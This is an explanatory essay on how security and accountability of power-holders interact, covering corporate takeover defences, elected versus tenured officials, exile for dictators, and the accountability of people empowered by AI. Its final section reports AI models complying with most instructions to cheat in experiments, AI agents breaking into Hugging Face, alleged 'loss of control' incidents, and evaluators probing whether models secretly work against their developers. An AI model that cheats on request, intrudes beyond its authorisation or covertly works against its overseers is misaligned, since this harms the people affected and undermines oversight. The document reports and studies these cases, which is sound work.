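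Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, take a position in between. They argue that a law's effect depends on court rulings and on the defences a company already has, and that some companies lobbied for the laws that protected them. Arizona's law was known as the "Greyhound Bill" because Greyhound's executives practically wrote it. According to Baker, they still think the laws added some protection, partly because using a poison pill has consequences for managers and directors. The quiet life remains a plausible account of what secure managers do, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looked in 2003.

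### Takeover threats and investment

Exposing executives to takeover can also do harm. *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988) considers a company whose shareholders know less about it than its managers do. Low profits may lead these shareholders to undervalue the company, so a raider can buy it for less than it is worth. A manager who wants to prevent this will keep current profits high, even if she has to give up a good investment.

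Suppose a healthy company is worth 100. A research project would raise its value to 110 but reduce this year's profits, and shareholders who see low profits cannot tell the company from a struggling one worth 60. If they think the two equally likely, they will value the company at 85. A raider who knows the truth can offer 90, and the shareholders will accept and lose 20. If such a bid has probability *p*, the company is worth 110 − 20*p* to its shareholders on average with the project, compared with 100 if the manager drops the project and reports good profits.

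Even a manager who cares only about her shareholders should therefore drop the project if a bid is more likely than not. If losing her job matters to her as much as a loss of 10 to shareholders, she will drop it once the probability of a bid is above a third.

The problem can also reinforce itself. If healthy companies always protect their profits, shareholders will take low profits as proof of trouble and value the company at 60. A raider could then buy it for 65, and even the selfless manager would drop the project if the risk were above 22%.

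The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) questions the evidence that such short-termism greatly reduces companies' long-term value.

In 1990, a new Massachusetts law imposed staggered boards on companies incorporated there. Daines, Li and Wang (2021), in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*, found that these companies then invested more in equipment and research, produced more and better patents, and had higher profits and a higher Tobin's Q. The gains were concentrated among innovating companies, especially those under close scrutiny from Wall Street, as Stein's model would predict.

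This looks like the opposite of the quiet life, since the protected managers did more. It also resembles Olson's argument that autocrats who expect to stay in power have a reason to invest. But Massachusetts had many technology companies, and such companies did well everywhere in the 1990s, which may explain part of the result. A matched comparison group reduces this problem but doesn't fully remove it.

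Two Delaware court rulings a few weeks apart allowed another test, which gave the opposite result. The first ruling weakened the ability of staggered boards to hold off a takeover, and the second restored it. Cohen and Wang (2013), in *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?*, compared how share prices responded and concluded that investors thought staggered boards made companies less valuable. After this work was challenged, Cohen and Wang (2017), in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, reported that new tests reinforced their conclusion.

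CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2016) describes a study that compared companies that changed their board structure with similar ones that did not. Value rose when a company adopted a staggered board and fell when it dropped one. But companies choose when to make such changes, and they may adopt a staggered board just as their prospects improve.

Both natural experiments could be right. The Delaware study measured what investors believed over a few weeks, and in Stein's model investors undervalue long-term projects. The companies also differed. Karpoff and Wittry conclude in their survey that defences have costs and benefits that vary between companies and over a company's life, which helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. A young drug company with nothing to sell for eight years may need protection from impatient shareholders, but a chain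 of department stores probably doesn't, because its shareholders can judge its managers by this year's sales.

### Hubris and the price of acquisitions

Acquisitions are useful for studying hubris. A company that buys another usually pays more than the market price, so its chief executive must believe she can make the target worth more than other investors think it is.

*The dark and bright sides of hubris*, a review, includes acquisitions among the decisions studied in research on hubris. In one of the best-known studies, Hayward and Hambrick (1997) examined 106 large acquisitions for three signs of hubris: the buyer's recent performance, recent press praise for its chief executive, and the executive's self-importance, judged by how far his pay exceeded that of the next best-paid executive. Each sign was strongly associated with higher premiums, and so were the three combined. On average,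 the buyers' shareholders lost money.

The association was stronger where the board was weak, meaning that many directors worked for the company or that the chief executive was also the chair. A weak board lets an overconfident executive go ahead without having to convince sceptical directors that the price is right.

However, all three signs could reflect something other than hubris. A company that has done well has more money to spend, and a large pay gap may reflect an executive's power rather than his vanity. Press praise is also a doubtful sign. *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2016) found that celebrity chief executives tended to pay smaller premiums, although they paid more when their company's earlier performance had differed from the industry average.

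Malmendier and Tate (2008) later inferred what chief executives believe from how they handled their own stock options. A chief executive's wealth already depends heavily on his company, so a cautious executive will cash in his options when they have gained a lot. One who keeps holding them is probably very optimistic about the company under his leadership. This is a better measure than flattering headlines, although some executives may hold on to their options to reassure investors.

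John, Liu and Taffler (2010), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, cite that work as showing that markets react badly to acquisitions by overconfident executives. They also consider the target's executive, who may overvalue his own company, and call a deal between two such executives a "perfect storm".

These executives seem very unlike the ones who wanted a quiet life. Bertrand and Mullainathan's explanation is that a study of acquisitions inevitably overrepresents managers who like to expand. Their own results describe the average manager. Security may therefore make most executives a little lazy while leaving a few free to make enormous mistakes, which an average would hardly reveal.

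### One person as chief executive and chair

Giving the chair to someone other than the chief executive may help when a weak board lets hubris do more damage, but Finkelstein and D'Aveni (1994), in *CEO Duality as a Double-Edged-Sword*, explain why directors might hesitate. Combining the jobs gives a company clear leadership, but it also weakens the board's supervision and helps to entrench the chief executive. Directors want both clear leadership and effective supervision, so a combined role does not prove that they have given in to the chief executive.

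Studies of performance have not settled which consideration matters more. *CEO duality and firm performance* examined 192 companies in 12 industries and found that those combining the roles performed better in some business environments and worse in others. Wharton faculty interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton saw no evidence that separating the roles generally improves performance. Enron and WorldCom both had separate chairs during their frauds.

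The timing of the chief executive's appointment as chair may matter more. In some companies, a new chief executive serves under a separate chair and takes over that role only after the directors have seen how she performs. *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO–chair duality* (2021) found no decline in these companies' accounting performance after the roles were joined. Two years later, share returns did start to fall behind those of similar companies in industries where companies are much alike, but not in more varied industries, where directors have more to learn about whether an executive suits the job. A probationary period may make it safer to give someone more power, though the effect seems to fade in some companies.

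### Why boards are often poor judges

A board has the formal powers to question a chief executive, cut her pay and dismiss her, but in practice its oversight has at least three weaknesses. The first is that chief executives often influence who joins the board and who stays on it. Economists usually treat pay as a tool for making executives serve shareholders, but the legal scholars Bebchuk and Fried argue that it is also part of the problem, because some pay arrangements look more like the result of executives' influence than a sensible incentive.

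A board learns about the company largely from the chief executive it is judging. When she proposes an acquisition, her staff prepare the forecasts, and the bankers who advise on the deal may earn far more if it goes ahead. A director with another full-time job will find it hard to show that the forecasts are too optimistic.

Finally, boards are slow to respond to bad decisions, since they meet a few times a year and the damage may take several years to show up in the accounts. By then the directors who approved the decision have a reason to defend it, because dismissing the chief executive would mean admitting their own mistake.

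The best-supported remedy is to have a large shareholder on the board, someone with a lot of their own money at stake. Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2003 paper summarises their earlier finding that chief executives' pay rose after the takeover laws, and rose more at companies with no large shareholder on the board. This finding is also the closest that research on these laws comes to evidence of self-dealing. Like their other results, it is weaker if the laws gave little real protection from takeovers. A large shareholder may also look after their own interests at the expense of smaller shareholders.

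The evidence on acquisition premiums gives some support for having independent directors, but it is only a correlation. A chief executive forceful enough to fill the board with his own staff might have overpaid for acquisitions under any board. There is even less support for a general rule that companies must separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

The results on staggered boards are evidence against a single rule for every company, because abolishing such boards everywhere could help shareholders of established companies but hurt those of young, innovative ones. A defence that expired after some years unless shareholders renewed it would fit the evidence better, since a company can outgrow its need for protection.

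A renewal vote would work only if shareholders felt free to vote against the chief executive. Gompers and colleagues note that a brokerage firm that votes against management may fear losing the company's investment-banking business. A secret ballot removes that fear because managers cannot see how each shareholder voted, but only 9% of the companies in their sample had one in 1998. At a dual-class company, a secret ballot would not help while the founder held most of the votes. Gompers and colleagues excluded dual-class companies, so their results do not cover some of the executives who are hardest to remove.

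## Whether power can be both secure and accountable

A founder who holds most of the votes at her company is secure, but the other shareholders cannot hold her to account. If they gained the power to dismiss her, she would become more accountable and less secure. If security and accountability always conflict like this, nobody can have the stable and accountable power that the popular claim recommends.

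### The argument from tension

The conflict can be stated as an argument:

1. Accountability works only if someone can credibly threaten the power-holder with a loss.
2. A power-holder who faces a threat of loss is insecure.
3. Insecure power-holders protect themselves at other people's expense.
4. Therefore, accountability leads power-holders to protect themselves at other people's expense.

The first premise is true, but the loss need not be the position itself. An appeal court can overturn a judge's ruling, which hurts her reputation but leaves her in her job. Oc and colleagues found that candid criticism alone can make power-holders less selfish. But small losses will not deter people who have a lot to gain. A minister who could steal ten million is unlikely to be deterred by an embarrassing report, so somebody must be able to remove her.

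The second premise rests on a confusion between a threat and the chance that someone will carry it out. A surgeon who never drinks at work can know that she would lose her licence for operating drunk without worrying about it. But she has reason to worry if the medical board often punishes innocent surgeons, or if a colleague who wants her job sits on it. How much accountability threatens an honest person's security therefore depends on how often the judges get it wrong, by mistake or on purpose.

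The third premise holds for only some kinds of insecurity. The experiments on stability have conflicting results, probably because fear of a rival encourages sabotage while fear of an inspector discourages cheating. Accountability is supposed to create fear of an inspector, so the premise is weakest for the kind of insecurity the argument depends on. But a power-holder can also respond to an inspector by hiding evidence, befriending the inspector, or doing what looks good instead of what is right. The last is the hardest to prevent because it breaks no rule.

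### The politician and the judge

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares an official who must win re-election with one who has tenure. The model has two decisions, and a politician faces an election between them. For each decision, the popular option is the one voters think is more likely to be right for the public. The official knows which option is actually right. She may share the public's aims or want the opposite, and voters cannot tell which. She cares about getting her own way and about keeping her job.

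Suppose the popular option is right 60% of the time, and an official has an 80% chance of sharing the public's aims. A tenured official follows her own judgement, so she makes the right decision 80% of the time. An elected official who cares mostly about her job panders. She picks the popular option whatever she knows, so the public gets no benefit from her expertise and she is right only 60% of the time. If officials had only a 50% chance of sharing the public's aims, a tenured official would be right half the time, while a panderer would still be right 60% of the time. So tenure is a good idea only if the officials who get it are likely enough to share the public's aims.

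Elections also let voters replace bad officials. The table includes this benefit by showing the expected number of right decisions out of two.

| Who decides | Officials share the public's aims with probability 0.8 | With probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| A tenured official | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| An elected official who panders | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| An elected official who does not pander | 1.63 | 1.05 |
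| An elected official, if voters soon learn who was right | 1.80 | 1.50 |

An official who cares more about the decision than about her job does not pander. Voters re-elect her if she made the popular choice and otherwise replace her with a newcomer. If each official has a 0.8 probability of sharing the voters' aims, elections raise the total by only about 0.03 compared with tenure, because popularity is a poor guide to an official's aims. Voters dismiss 44% of officials, and nearly three-quarters of these shared the voters' aims and had made a correct but unpopular choice. If voters always learned the truth before the election, they would dismiss only officials with opposed aims, and the total would rise to 1.76.

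In the last row, voters are likely to learn the truth in time and officials badly want to keep their jobs. Even an official with opposed aims then makes the right first decision, because she expects voters to find out. If keeping the job is worth twice as much to her as getting her way once, she does this only when the chance of discovery is above 50%. But when every official behaves well, voters learn nothing about their aims, so an official with opposed aims wins re-election and makes the wrong decision once she no longer has an election to face.

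Tenure therefore suits questions that the public knows little about and where results take years to appear. Maskin and Tirole add that an elected official has less reason to study a difficult question if she may lose her job for acting on what she learns. They would also give tenured officials narrower powers, since nobody can remove a tenured official because of her decisions. They favour tenure when a majority might seriously harm a minority.

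There is some evidence that judges respond to elections. Besley and Payne found that people filed more employment-discrimination charges in American states where judges face re-election. Among states with appointed judges, those with life terms had the fewest charges. This pattern suggests that elected judges decided cases differently, perhaps by awarding higher damages, but it does not show that they decided them worse.

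The model leaves out ordinary misconduct. Its bad officials want the wrong policy but do not take bribes, and nobody can ever remove a tenured official. Real judges can lose their posts for taking bribes but keep them after an unpopular ruling. Several institutions try to distinguish misconduct from unwelcome decisions in this way.

### Protecting officials without protecting misconduct

| Design | What it protects the holder against | Who decides on removal | How it can fail |
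|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, non-renewable term | Early dismissal, and having to please whoever could reappoint her | Nobody before the term ends, unless another rule allows it | She may try to please her next employer |
| Removal only for stated cause | Dismissal for unwelcome decisions | Often whoever appointed her, with courts checking the reasons | Someone may use a minor or false charge as a pretext |
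| Protected pay and pension | Financial punishment | Another rule governs removal | A large bribe may outweigh the pension |
| Independent agency | Day-to-day political pressure | The founding law names someone, often the president | Politicians may apply pressure through its budget |

A non-renewable term removes one reason to pander and limits how long a bad official can do harm. Judges on Germany's constitutional court, for example, serve a single term of 12 years. But a bank regulator with a year left may go easy on banks that could hire her. A ban on taking such jobs would reduce the temptation but might discourage good candidates from becoming regulators. On the length of the term, Maskin and Tirole weigh the cost of training a newcomer against the risk of keeping a bad official for too long.

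The US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, combines long terms with removal for cause. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). One term ends every two years, so a president who serves four years can normally fill only two of the seven seats. A company's staggered board delays an outsider from gaining control in the same way.

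In August 2025, President Trump said he was removing Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook because of alleged mortgage fraud before she took office, which she denies. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she could stay, because he had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond. The Daily Record's *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s unprecedented bid to fire Fed’s Cook* (2026) reports that the 1913 law protecting governors from removal without "cause" did not define the term or set a procedure for removal. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that cause should be a "substantial threshold", since otherwise any misstep "could provide a ready pretext" for removing a governor.

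The Court did not decide whether the allegation was true. Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook* quotes Cook as calling it a "manufactured pretext" for punishing her decisions on interest rates. A rule about removal for cause has to work whether an allegation is true or manufactured. An accuser can have a political motive and still be right, so whoever judges the case must consider the evidence separately from the motive. The definition of cause must also be broad enough that a lazy or incompetent official can lose the job.

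On the same day, the Court struck down similar protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) explains that commissioners had seven-year terms and presidents could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that only officials whom the president can remove "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

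Roberts's reasoning is also an argument about accountability, although the Court was interpreting the Constitution rather than choosing the best design. He identifies a real problem, because voters have no obvious way to hold a protected commissioner responsible for bad decisions. But his solution relies on voters to hold the president accountable, and they have only one vote every four years to judge everything a president does. A president in a second term cannot run again. A commissioner whom the president can dismiss at will may therefore answer to the president while neither answers much to the public.

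Protecting officials' pay prevents a subtler form of pressure. Congress cannot cut a federal judge's salary while she is in office, so it cannot use her pay to punish her for a ruling it dislikes. A pension that officials forfeit for serious wrongdoing can also deter misconduct at the end of a term, when they no longer have a job to lose. Former American presidents, for example, receive a pension unless the Senate removed them from office. But if an official would lose a pension worth $1 million and thinks she has a 20% chance of getting caught, her expected loss is $200,000, so a larger bribe may still tempt her.

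An independent agency extends this protection from individuals to a whole organisation. Miller and Whitford (2016), in *Above Politics*, argue that economic development requires stable property rights and enforceable contracts, and that ordinary majority politics often undermines both. Politicians might all gain from promising to leave an agency alone, but they have trouble keeping that promise. On this account, agencies gain their independence when the branches of government cannot agree on how to overrule them.

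An agency that politicians cannot easily control could also abuse its power. Miller and Whitford think professionalism is the best safeguard, since a trained economist or engineer has absorbed her profession's norms and works among people who share them. Their chapter on professionalism opens by describing professionals as hard to control but fairly easy to predict. Predictability is valuable to a business deciding whether to build a factory, but it is less reassuring when a profession is predictably wrong or predictably protects its own members. Colleagues who share a blind spot will not correct it.

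Formal independence also gives an agency little protection if politicians control its funding. The introduction to *Above Politics* describes how Edwin Gray, who chaired the regulator of American savings banks in the 1980s, needed Congress to refill the fund that insured their deposits. The Speaker of the House, Jim Wright, wanted favourable treatment for a bankrupt borrower. Gray agreed without being threatened with dismissal, and Wright let the funding bill come to a vote.

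Politicians can use an agency's independence to escape accountability. *Delegation and accountability*, by Fox and Jordan, presents a model in which a legislator can sometimes gain plausible deniability by handing a decision to an expert agency, because voters who dislike the result cannot tell whether the legislator wanted it. Delegation may therefore make the agency's staff less dependent on politics while making elected politicians harder to judge.

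### Safe exits for rulers

These designs assume that an official can leave office and go home. A dictator may expect prison or execution instead, so he has much more to lose. Goemans argues in *Which Way Out?* (2008) that how a leader loses office, for example through illness, an election or a coup, significantly affects what happens to him afterwards. He and Alexandre Debs later extended this reasoning to war. In their theory, leaders make concessions for peace more readily if losing office would do them little harm and if the war's outcome has little effect on how long they stay in power.

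Suppose a ruler who is losing a civil war values keeping power at 100, quiet retirement abroad at 0 and prison at −100. If he fights on, he has a 20% chance of winning and otherwise goes to prison, so fighting on is worth −60 to him on average. If stepping down also means prison, he will fight on as long as he has any chance of winning. If he can retire abroad now, he will leave unless he thinks he has a better than even chance of winning.

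Exile used to offer this kind of retirement. OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice* cites Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who went to Hawaii, and Idi Amin of Uganda, who settled in Saudi Arabia. In 1998, governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. Pinochet's arrest was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes.

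Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found that before 1998, leaders who had presided over atrocities went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders. Since then, they have been about six times less likely to do so. Escribà-Folch and Krcmaric (2017) report in *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* that other leaders still leave at the old rate, so a general decline in exile cannot explain the change. Some guilty leaders still find a host. Syria's Bashar al-Assad, an early example of a leader who refused to go, fled to Russia in December 2024 after more than 13 years of civil war.

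Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), found two further changes after 1998. Civil conflicts lasted significantly longer when leaders guilty of atrocities were in power, which had not been true before. Leaders also became about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities, perhaps because they wanted to keep the option of exile. If so, the prospect of prosecution prevents some atrocities and prolongs some wars for the same reason, which is that guilty leaders can no longer count on exile.

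The evidence that guilty leaders cling to power is stronger than the evidence for deterrence. The finding on exile comes from comparing guilty leaders with others over the same years, whereas the fivefold fall in atrocities comes from comparing all leaders before and after a single date. Many other things were changing at the time, including international peacekeeping and the number of elected governments, and some of them may have reduced atrocities independently of the courts.

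The trade-off depends on how much a ruler would gain from atrocities. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance that he will one day need exile, and that he would go to prison instead if he had committed atrocities. With the values above, the risk of prison lowers his expected payoff by 30. A ruler who would gain 20 from atrocities is deterred, but one who would gain 40 commits them and later refuses to step down. A guarantee of exile for everybody would shorten the second ruler's war, but it would also encourage the first to commit atrocities.

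By the time mediators consider letting a ruler go, the atrocities have usually happened. Letting him go may then save thousands of lives, but it also leads other rulers to expect the same treatment. A safe exit is much easier to justify for a ruler who has not committed atrocities, since it weakens deterrence only slightly and gives him a reason to keep his record clean. For a guilty ruler, exile may sometimes be the less bad option when a war could otherwise last for years, but a standing promise of exile would remove most of the deterrent.

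An amnesty, or promise not to prosecute, would let a ruler stay at home, but his successors may break it. Foreign courts need not respect it either, as Pinochet's arrest in London showed. Kim (2024) argues that rebel leaders guilty of serious crimes have found exile more attractive as amnesties at home have become harder to get, and that they look for countries where prosecution is unlikely. Krcmaric found the opposite for rulers. Perhaps rebels have less to give up, since they do not control a state that could protect them at home. For both rulers and rebels, a few countries willing to take them in could undo much of the deterrent effect of prosecution.

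### What the judging body needs

The best way to resolve the tension is probably to protect power-holders from rivals and reprisals, but not from removal for misconduct. An honest ruler could then plan for the long term, which Olson thought was the main benefit of a stable autocracy, while a dishonest one would still risk removal. How well this works depends on who decides what counts as misconduct and who is guilty of it.

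Suppose a board reviews every official once a year. An honest official's security depends on how often the board removes honest officials, while the deterrent to dishonesty depends on how much more often it removes dishonest ones.

| Judging body | Honest officials removed each year | Dishonest officials removed each year | Extra risk from misconduct | Honest officials left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
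| Accurate | 1% | 30% | 29 points | 90% |
| Inaccurate | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 35% |
| Controlled by the officials | 0% | 0% | None | 100% |
| Controlled by their rivals | 30% | 30% | None | 3% |

Security and accountability do not always conflict, since the accurate body provides more of both than the inaccurate one. When rivals are in control, officials are very insecure but have no reason to behave well, because honesty does not protect them. They may as well spend their time fighting the rivals.

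Even an accurate body must choose how much proof to require, so some tension between security and accountability remains. If it requires more proof, fewer honest officials will lose their posts, but more dishonest ones will keep theirs. Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once, which is a good reason to give the body access to accounts and to protect witnesses.

The body also needs to be independent of everyone with a stake in the result, so nobody who might inherit the post should vote. Its funding should not depend on the people it judges or on their opponents, or its members could end up in Gray's position. It should tell the accused the charge, hear the reply and publish its reasons, so that outsiders can recognise a pretext.

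Someone would still have to oversee the judges. Electing them would be risky, since Maskin and Tirole suggest that monitors who answer to voters may pander just as politicians do. It may be safer to give judges tenure and very narrow powers. They could decide whether an official took a bribe, for instance, but not whether her policy was wise or who should replace her. A corrupt judge could then do less damage and would have less to offer anyone who wanted to control the court.

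Finally, the body must be able to enforce its decisions. A court can remove a minister because the police will obey it. If a ruler's own guards decide whether he stays in power, he is accountable mainly to them, and they may care more about being paid on time than about whether he tortures people.

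## Holding AI-empowered individuals to account

Powerful people have nearly always needed many helpers, and those helpers have played a part in holding them to account. A ruler's guards can stop obeying him, for example, and a minister's civil servants can tell a newspaper what she is doing. AI may let some people manage with far fewer helpers. An AI-empowered individual is a person whose capacity to affect others comes mainly from AI systems that they control or that augment their own abilities.

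The head of an AI laboratory might direct thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An immigration official might use AI to choose whom to investigate, draft the orders and answer the appeals. A private investor might have much better advice than her tenants, her business partners and the town council, and use it to outmanoeuvre them.

The laboratory head is the least hypothetical of these. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) describes an investigation of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that were accurate, 50 people could do work that used to take 600. But the figure comes from interviews and informal polls, so the true one may be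 much lower. Human researchers also still controlled the work.

### Accountability without staff

AI affects each part of accountability differently in the three cases.

| | Laboratory head | Immigration official | Private investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to answer to | A board, and perhaps a regulator | Superiors, courts and legislators | Nobody, unless she breaks a law or a contract |
| Information | Logs, which he may control | Case files, with few clerks who saw them made | Private conversations with her adviser |
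| Reasons | He can explain his orders, but perhaps not what the agents did | She can say that the system chose | Nobody may demand any |
| Judgement | Directors need technical help, often from his own staff | Courts see one case at a time | Outsiders can't easily tell skill from manipulation |
| Sanction | Dismissal, if someone can cut off his access | Dismissal, or reversal of her decisions | A lawsuit after the harm |

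The official is still subject to the courts whether or not she has a staff, but she no longer has a clerk who notices that everyone on this week's list went to the same protest. A clerk can refuse to process the list, object to it in a meeting, or report it to a journalist, and a court can later call him as a witness. If a judge asks the official why the system picked a particular family, she may truthfully reply that she doesn't know.

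AI could also make dismissal less effective at removing someone's power. When a minister loses her job, her civil servants start taking orders from her successor, but a laboratory head who keeps the passwords after his dismissal would still control thousands of AI helpers.

The investor loses less, because she never needed a large staff. But she may stop consulting the solicitor who would have told her a plan was legal but cruel.

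### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what happens when AI replaces human helpers. In the first of its four main studies, 597 people observed ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point reported. Always claiming a six would earn 60 cents, compared with about 35 for honest reporting. Some participants reported their own rolls. The others had a machine report for them, and the researchers randomly varied how these participants instructed it.

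| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the three machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar.

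Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. The dial lets them ask for profit without asking for a lie. It may exaggerate the effect a little, because someone who set it one notch short of full accuracy may not have thought of that as cheating. Still, a laboratory head who tells his agents to get a test score up by Friday is giving a similar instruction, and he may never learn how they raised it.

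In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents, and 975 others played the human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked AI agents for it more often. The fourth study replaced the die with a tax return, on which participants declared their earnings and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Here people asked AI agents to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of the income and AI agents 82.9%.

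Human and AI agents differed far more in how they responded. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

A difference of this size matters more when an order needs several people or AI systems to comply. Suppose the immigration official wants an unlawful detention, which requires an analyst, a lawyer and an arresting officer. If each would comply 40% of the time, independently of the others, all three would comply about 6% of the time. Three copies of one AI model in those roles are likely to react alike, so if the model complies 60% of the time, all three could comply almost that often. Human colleagues also influence one another, and frightened staff may all comply together, so the contrast would be smaller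 in practice.

The researchers also tried adding warnings. The most effective one explicitly banned the specific lie and was placed at the end of the user's instructions. This is a problem for accountability because the user is the person who wants to cheat, so someone else would have to foresee the lie and add the ban.

The studies used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. But GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings, so we can't assume that newer models are stricter. The stakes were also tiny, and no participant held power over anyone, so the studies cannot show whether delegation tempts powerful people more than others.

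The tax study seems to be the closest to a replication so far, and the same team ran it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) accepts the findings and predicts that dishonesty will grow as people delegate more, but it calls for further research and does not repeat the experiments.

Some separate evidence applies to the investor's situation, in which AI only advises. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), 1,572 people read advice before a die-rolling task. Advice that encouraged lying made people lie more, and the effect was about as large when GPT-2, an early and weak language model, wrote the advice as when a person did. *Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023) found that advice encouraging honesty did not make people more honest. An adviser who tells the investor that everybody cheats may therefore worsen the investor's conduct more than a scrupulous adviser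 would improve it.

### Who would read the records

Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. An official who wants a critic investigated can hint at it to a subordinate in conversation, but she has to give a machine some kind of instruction, which the machine can store. A stored instruction is harder to revise than one's memory of a conversation. Such records should help procedural accountability, the kind that removed the effect of power on self-serving decisions in Pitesa and Thau's experiments.

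She could avoid this by giving the AI a vague goal. "Maximise removals this quarter" looks respectable in a log, and the experiments suggest that people who cheat do so by setting vague goals.

Reading what the agents did is harder because there is so much of it. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 200 actions a day. A person who spent 30 seconds on each record could read 960 in an eight-hour day, so reading all 200,000 would take more than 200 people. Two people could check about 1% of them. A random 1% sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one improper action if the agents had taken 100, but only a 1% chance if they had taken one. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch an official who discriminates routinely, but not a laboratory head who steals something once.

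Investigators have already faced this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers investigated the break-in and had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

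AI readers will presumably improve, but someone other than the person under review should still choose and run them, and should keep a copy of the records that the person under review can't delete. It also makes sense to start with that person's own instructions, because they are far fewer than the actions and are better evidence of what he intended.

None of this suits the investor. Recording everything she asks her adviser would be surveillance of a private citizen who has done nothing wrong, and most people would reasonably object. Recording what her AI does to others, such as signing contracts or making payments, would be easier to justify.

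### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Records help only if the people who read them can act. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The company's structure seemed designed to allow this, because a nonprofit board controlled the business and investors could not outvote it. Four of the six directors were enough to remove him.

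Sam Altman's dismissal as OpenAI's chief executive lasted five days. More than 700 of the company's about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, was ready to hire them. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

In 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In 2025, another director, the scientist Ilya Sutskever, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo against Altman for the independent directors. Much of the evidence in it came from one other executive, Mira Murati.

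The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss, but they could not make the dismissal last. They explained almost nothing to the staff, many of whom stood to make money from a share sale that the crisis put at risk. A board that had investigated properly and published its reasons might have kept more of their support. This single, clumsy attempt shows that a formal power can fail, but not that it must.

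Insiders supplied the evidence against Altman, but the workforce as a whole brought him back. If AI agents had been doing most of the work, a walkout would have mattered much less, and the outcome would have depended on who controlled access to the computers. With that control, a board might find it easier to dismiss a chief executive than it was in 2023, but a chief executive who had it would not need the signatures of 700 employees to keep his job.

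OpenAI has since restructured. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the nonprofit kept total control only over the narrow area of safety and security decisions, under commitments that state attorneys general obtained. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the one at Hugging Face. A court can compel evidence to test these allegations, and it can punish a company even if all its staff support its chief executive.

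### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models in training, follow the decisions about them and talk to staff. They could also check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

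Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company began giving a METR team this kind of access in October. METR will publish its risk assessments.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, and their terms are narrower. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar problems.

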